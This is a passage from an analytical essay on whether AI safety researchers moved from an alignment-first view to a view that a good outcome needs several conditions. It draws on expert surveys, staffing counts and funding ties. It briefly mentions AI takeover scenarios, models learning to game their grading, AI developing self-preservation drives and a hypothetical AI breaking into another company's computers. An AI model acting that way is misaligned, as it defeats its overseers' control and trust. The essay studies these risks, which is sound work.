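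| Yudkowsky | 2001–2010: build a friendly AI first, since treaties would be too hard | 2023–2025: stop everyone from building superintelligence | Nobody is close to solving alignment |
| Christiano | 2018–2019: gradual takeoff, with misalignment as the main danger | 2026: high risk of an AI takeover within three years | Training rewards high scores, and models are learning to game the grading |
| Karnofsky | 2016: wrote about misuse of AI | 2023: moderate measures could improve the odds of avoiding a takeover | Roughly human-level AI might be easy to align |
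| Dai | Early days: feared competition between AIs and human philosophical error | 2019: a long list of things that could each cause a disaster | Considers many of these worries old |

Yudkowsky changed his mind the most, but about what to do rather than how many conditions success requires. Christiano has treated misalignment as the central risk throughout, including in his 2021 exchange with Critch.

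Of the five, Bostrom comes closest to moving from one condition to several. But *Superintelligence* already had chapters on competition and strategy, so this could be partly a change of emphasis. Karnofsky was writing about misuse before the governance field had properly started. None of them gives the simplest explanation, that they used to think alignment was enough and a new argument convinced them otherwise.

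Five famous authors are a poor sample. People who changed their minds and lost interest stopped writing about the subject, and most people in the field don't publish their opinions.

### What the surveys found

The best evidence that ordinary members of the field changed their minds comes from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). In August 2020, they sent questions to 135 researchers, mostly at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The respondents had to imagine that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and estimate the chance that each of these was the cause:

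- a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in *Superintelligence*;
- many systems trained by accident to seek influence fail catastrophically, as in Christiano's "bang";
- systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, as in his "whimper";
- AI makes a war between humans worse or more likely;
- somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The median estimate for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, except for "other scenarios", which got 20%. Respondents disagreed a lot despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10% each. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (complete certainty).

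The first three scenarios involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them a total of 50%. So by 2020 a typical researcher in this sample thought that up to half of the risk came from something else. (It may have been less than half, since "other scenarios" could include further kinds of misalignment.)

Clarke and colleagues also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario since their first year in the field. New people joining the field can't explain this, because each respondent was comparing their current view with their earlier one. But people don't always remember what they used to believe. Some may have moved to one of Christiano's scenarios, which also depend on misalignment, and others may have decided that a different disaster would probably come first. The survey also missed anyone who had changed their mind so completely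 that they left the field.

Another weakness was the definition of a catastrophe "due to AI", which included disasters that better decisions about AI could have avoided. It technically covered a nuclear war that happened because nobody had yet built an aligned AI that would have prevented it. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to include such cases, and Clarke and colleagues agreed that they should have been clearer.

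Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran a shorter survey in May 2021. He contacted about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been for either of two reasons:

1. humanity didn't do enough technical safety research;
2. AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

The median answers were 20% and 30%. Several people said they gave the second question a higher number because researchers might solve the problem but developers might ignore the solution, or those who used it might lose out to competitors. These are examples of claim (a), that politics decides whether alignment gets done. Bensinger didn't ask about disasters involving aligned systems, so his survey can't show how many people accepted the multi-condition view.

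The results depend a lot on who answers. In the 2020 survey, the median estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI of *any* kind was 10%. Bensinger's respondents gave a median of 30% to misalignment alone, which is only one way such a catastrophe could happen. People from MIRI gave a median of 70% on that question, and they made up 19% of the respondents who named an employer, compared with 2% in 2020. They don't explain the whole difference, since the median was still 26% after excluding both them and the people who named no employer. The 2020 survey may also have made low numbers seem normal, because it offered 14 possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%.

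Bensinger also tested his 2017 prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. In 2021, only 11 out of 19 did. He thought this partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but his guess may also have been wrong from the start.

### Technical and governance staff

Hiring more governance researchers will change the field's average opinion if their views are very different from those of technical researchers, but the 2020 survey found only a small difference. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in government and policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, and technical people somewhat more worried about failures to solve technical problems. The estimates looked like roughly 10% from one group and 15% from the other, which is a large relative difference but hardly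 suggests two opposing camps.

Ten of the 15 technical researchers who counted towards Bensinger's prediction put the risk above 10%, compared with only one of the other four people. Four people are too few to draw conclusions from.

Interviews give a better idea of why people disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports 17 conversations with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven at least partly accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. Some were more worried about instability, extreme inequality or a collapse of institutions. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of permanent, extreme concentration of wealth and power at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that people would stop trusting banks and courts if those institutions relied on AI that didn't follow social and legal rules.

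When the interviewer asked how the field might prevent a catastrophe, eight people emphasised technical solutions and seven regulation, although two others said they weren't enthusiastic about regulation. The remaining eight people weren't necessarily against it, since the interviewer didn't raise every subject with everyone. One past mistake that came up was that the field had ignored policy. No one from MIRI was available, so the alignment-first view probably had fewer defenders than in a representative group.

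### Newer and broader surveys

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts more generally. Of the 1,090 people sent the questions, 111 answered. Only about ten of those were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users could always switch off, and the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

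The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety. Field suggests that better explanations would help, but Trammell's filter could also explain this pattern, since people who find the first argument unconvincing seldom read the rest. The survey had no question about whether alignment would be enough, so it is better evidence of whether experts worry than of what they think has to go right.

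Misalignment is less prominent in surveys of larger groups. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. An open question like this shows what people think of first, and someone who answers "misinformation" may also believe that AI could cause human extinction.

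MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* collected the judgements of more than 270 experts on 24 risks. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the experts thought 18 had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if people carried on as usual. Five stayed above 10% even with practical countermeasures: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralisation of power. At least four of these five could happen even if AI does exactly what its owners want.

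This may be weaker support for the multi-condition view than it looks, because "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. The experts may well agree that many things have to go right to avoid serious harm but disagree about what would ruin humanity's future.

In February 2026, leaders and prominent thinkers at a summit on existential security gave much higher estimates. The median estimate among 59 of them was a 25% chance that humanity would become extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* agreed that people become AI safety leaders partly because they are very worried about AI. The commenter added that people who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend such a summit.

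These surveys can't be combined to show how opinion changed over time, because their questions and respondents differed. The 10% from 2020 and the 25% from 2026 could both be accurate even if nobody had changed their estimate.

### How hiring could change the average

The field's staff changed considerably during the same years. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that about 300 full-time-equivalent people worked on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 100 on non-technical work such as governance, policy and advocacy. The estimates for 2025 were 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work.

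A *composition effect* is a change in a group's average opinion that occurs because its membership changes, without any member changing their mind. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of technical staff and 70% of non-technical staff hold the multi-condition view in both years.

| Year | Technical staff with the view | Non-technical staff with the view | Everyone with the view |
|---|---|---|---|
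| 2022 | 60 of 300 | 70 of 100 | 130 of 400 (32.5%) |
| 2025 | 120 of 600 | 350 of 500 | 470 of 1,100 (42.7%) |

The average rises by about ten percentage points although neither group's opinions have changed. Even if the shares in the two groups had fallen to 15% and 65% by 2025, the average would still have risen to 37.7%.

People changing their minds could produce the same result. If the field had kept its 2022 staffing and the share among technical staff had risen from 20% to about 34%, the average would also have reached 42.7%. Readers of a survey that reported only the average couldn't tell which had happened.

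The size of the effect depends on the gap between the two groups, which is 50 percentage points in the example but was about five on particular scenarios in the 2020 survey. Non-technical staff went from 25% of the field to about 45%, so a five-point gap would change the average by only about one point. Probabilities for scenarios aren't the same as support for the multi-condition view, but this is some reason to doubt that hiring alone changed the field's opinions much.

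The headcounts are also rough. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then intuitively estimated the number for each organisation. The 2025 count included organisations that the 2022 one had left out. For the 2025 count, McAleese also assumed that every organisation had always been its current size, which makes the early figures too high. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research in 2015, while the new model gave about 50.

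Growth from 100 to 500 people in three years is about 71% a year, but McAleese's analysis of the new data gives only about 30% for non-technical staff and 21% for technical staff. Working backwards from 2025 at those rates gives roughly 230 non-technical and 340 technical people in 2022. With the same invented opinions, the average would have started at about 40%, and hiring would have raised it by less than three points.

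The list of non-technical organisations also shows how the boundaries of the field have changed. Organisations founded in 2023 or later employ about 40% of the people on it, including 50 at the European AI Office and 25 at Britain's AI Security Institute. The list also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which developed largely outside the circle around Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Many of these people never held the alignment-first view, so they did not have to change their minds.

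### Who funds and recruits

80,000 Hours pointed out that arguments influence who joins and what donors fund. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) identified four main ways the community develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Each can persuade people, recruit them, or do both. For example, a student might read a forum post, enter a competition on its subject and end up with a job.

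According to an announcement of a talk by Ahmed at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, members of this community have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. That could make the same idea appear to have several independent sources. For example, a policy analyst and a company researcher who both worry about loss of control may have learned about it on the same forum.

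Donors also had close personal ties to researchers and companies. In a disclosure about its grant to OpenAI, quoted in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Open Philanthropy said that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy hoped the partnership would give it a role in OpenAI's approach to "safety and governance issues". So an important funder already cared about both safety and governance, and it later funded the think tank CSET. It is hard to say whether governance work grew because of the arguments for it or because a few donors found those arguments persuasive.

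Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that the field built its own institutions outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths. A small field that funds its own jobs can reward agreement without anyone intending it. For example, someone applying for a grant to study AI and dictatorship has good reason to describe dictatorship as a major risk. But a member of MIRI has denied that pessimism was financially rewarding, and doubted that the institute had more money than it would have had if its members had been optimists.

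Social pressure can also affect what people say. One respondent to the 2020 survey remembered feeling uneasy about giving a 65% probability where reputable colleagues might say 10%, even though the answers seemed anonymous. If people become more willing to admit an unusual worry, their beliefs will appear to have changed even if they haven't.

### What events can explain

The main arguments that disaster is possible even with obedient AI were published before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so ChatGPT can't have caused them. Dafoe published his agenda in 2018, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about structural risk in 2019, and Critch's stories of automated companies came out in 2021. ChatGPT probably did bring these arguments a much larger audience. Governments held their first AI safety summit a year after its release, and non-technical work grew faster from about 2023, according to McAleese's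 data.

Earlier events could have influenced those arguments. OpenAI launched in December 2015 and AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, both before Dafoe began drafting his agenda. OpenAI's plans made Bostrom's 2017 talk on openness topical. Competition between laboratories had been an assumption in a mathematical model in 2013, and a few years later it was publicly visible.

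The same event can support different conclusions. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo showed that progress could suddenly break a trend, but others continued to expect gradual progress. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Daniel Filan recalled that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, because that was the exciting breakthrough at the time. He wondered whether people were now making the same mistake with language models.

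New systems did change the argument for some people. Alex Turner, another of the experts interviewed, thought that language models had undermined the case for expecting a misaligned takeover. He would have been more worried if users had to specify every detail to get a simple program, but models usually do what users have in mind after only a few words. He thought that if an AI ever took over, it would be because a person had asked it to. He had moved towards seeing misuse as the main danger, based on evidence that didn't exist in 2014.

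A commenter on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* said that successes with narrow AI had made it easier to believe that people could build a superintelligence piece by piece, without needing an AI that could do most of the work of improving itself. The commenter called this mostly a change of emphasis, but the successes could just as well count as events that led to a new argument.

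Yudkowsky's change of strategy is also hard to classify. He announced his despair about alignment seven months before ChatGPT was released, but he called for a worldwide moratorium four months after the release, when the public and politicians had suddenly become interested in AI. He wanted a moratorium because he was pessimistic about alignment, and the new interest probably made him think it was worth asking for one.

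### What repeated surveys could show

Counting people isn't enough to separate the effect of new arguments from the effect of new people joining the field. Suppose Dafoe's agenda convinces a funder to pay for twenty governance jobs, and most of the applicants already agree with it. A count would show twenty new people and one changed mind, even though a new argument caused both changes.

Surveying the same people every few years would help show why views changed. The invented example below starts with 100 people in 2027. By 2030, 20 have left and 40 have joined. Among the 80 who stayed, eight more have adopted the multi-condition view than have dropped it.

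| Stage | People with the view | Share | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in 2027 | 30 of 100 | 30% | – |
| After some people leave | 25 of 80 | 31.25% | +1.25 |
| After those who stay change their minds | 33 of 80 | 41.25% | +10 |
| After new people join | 57 of 120 | 47.5% | +6.25 |

Here, most of the rise comes from people who changed their minds, and a bit more than a third comes from new arrivals. Two surveys, each of whoever was in the field at the time, would have shown only the total rise.

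The survey would still need a question about why people's views changed. Someone who stayed might have changed their mind because of a paper, a conversation or an AI system that broke into another company's computers. Newcomers could say what brought them in and what they believed before. The survey would also need to follow people who left, since their reasons might be the most informative.

The most useful question would be how likely people think a good outcome is if alignment succeeds. Someone who answers 98% in 2027 and 70% in 2030 has moved towards the view that a good outcome depends on more than alignment, whether or not they have changed jobs.
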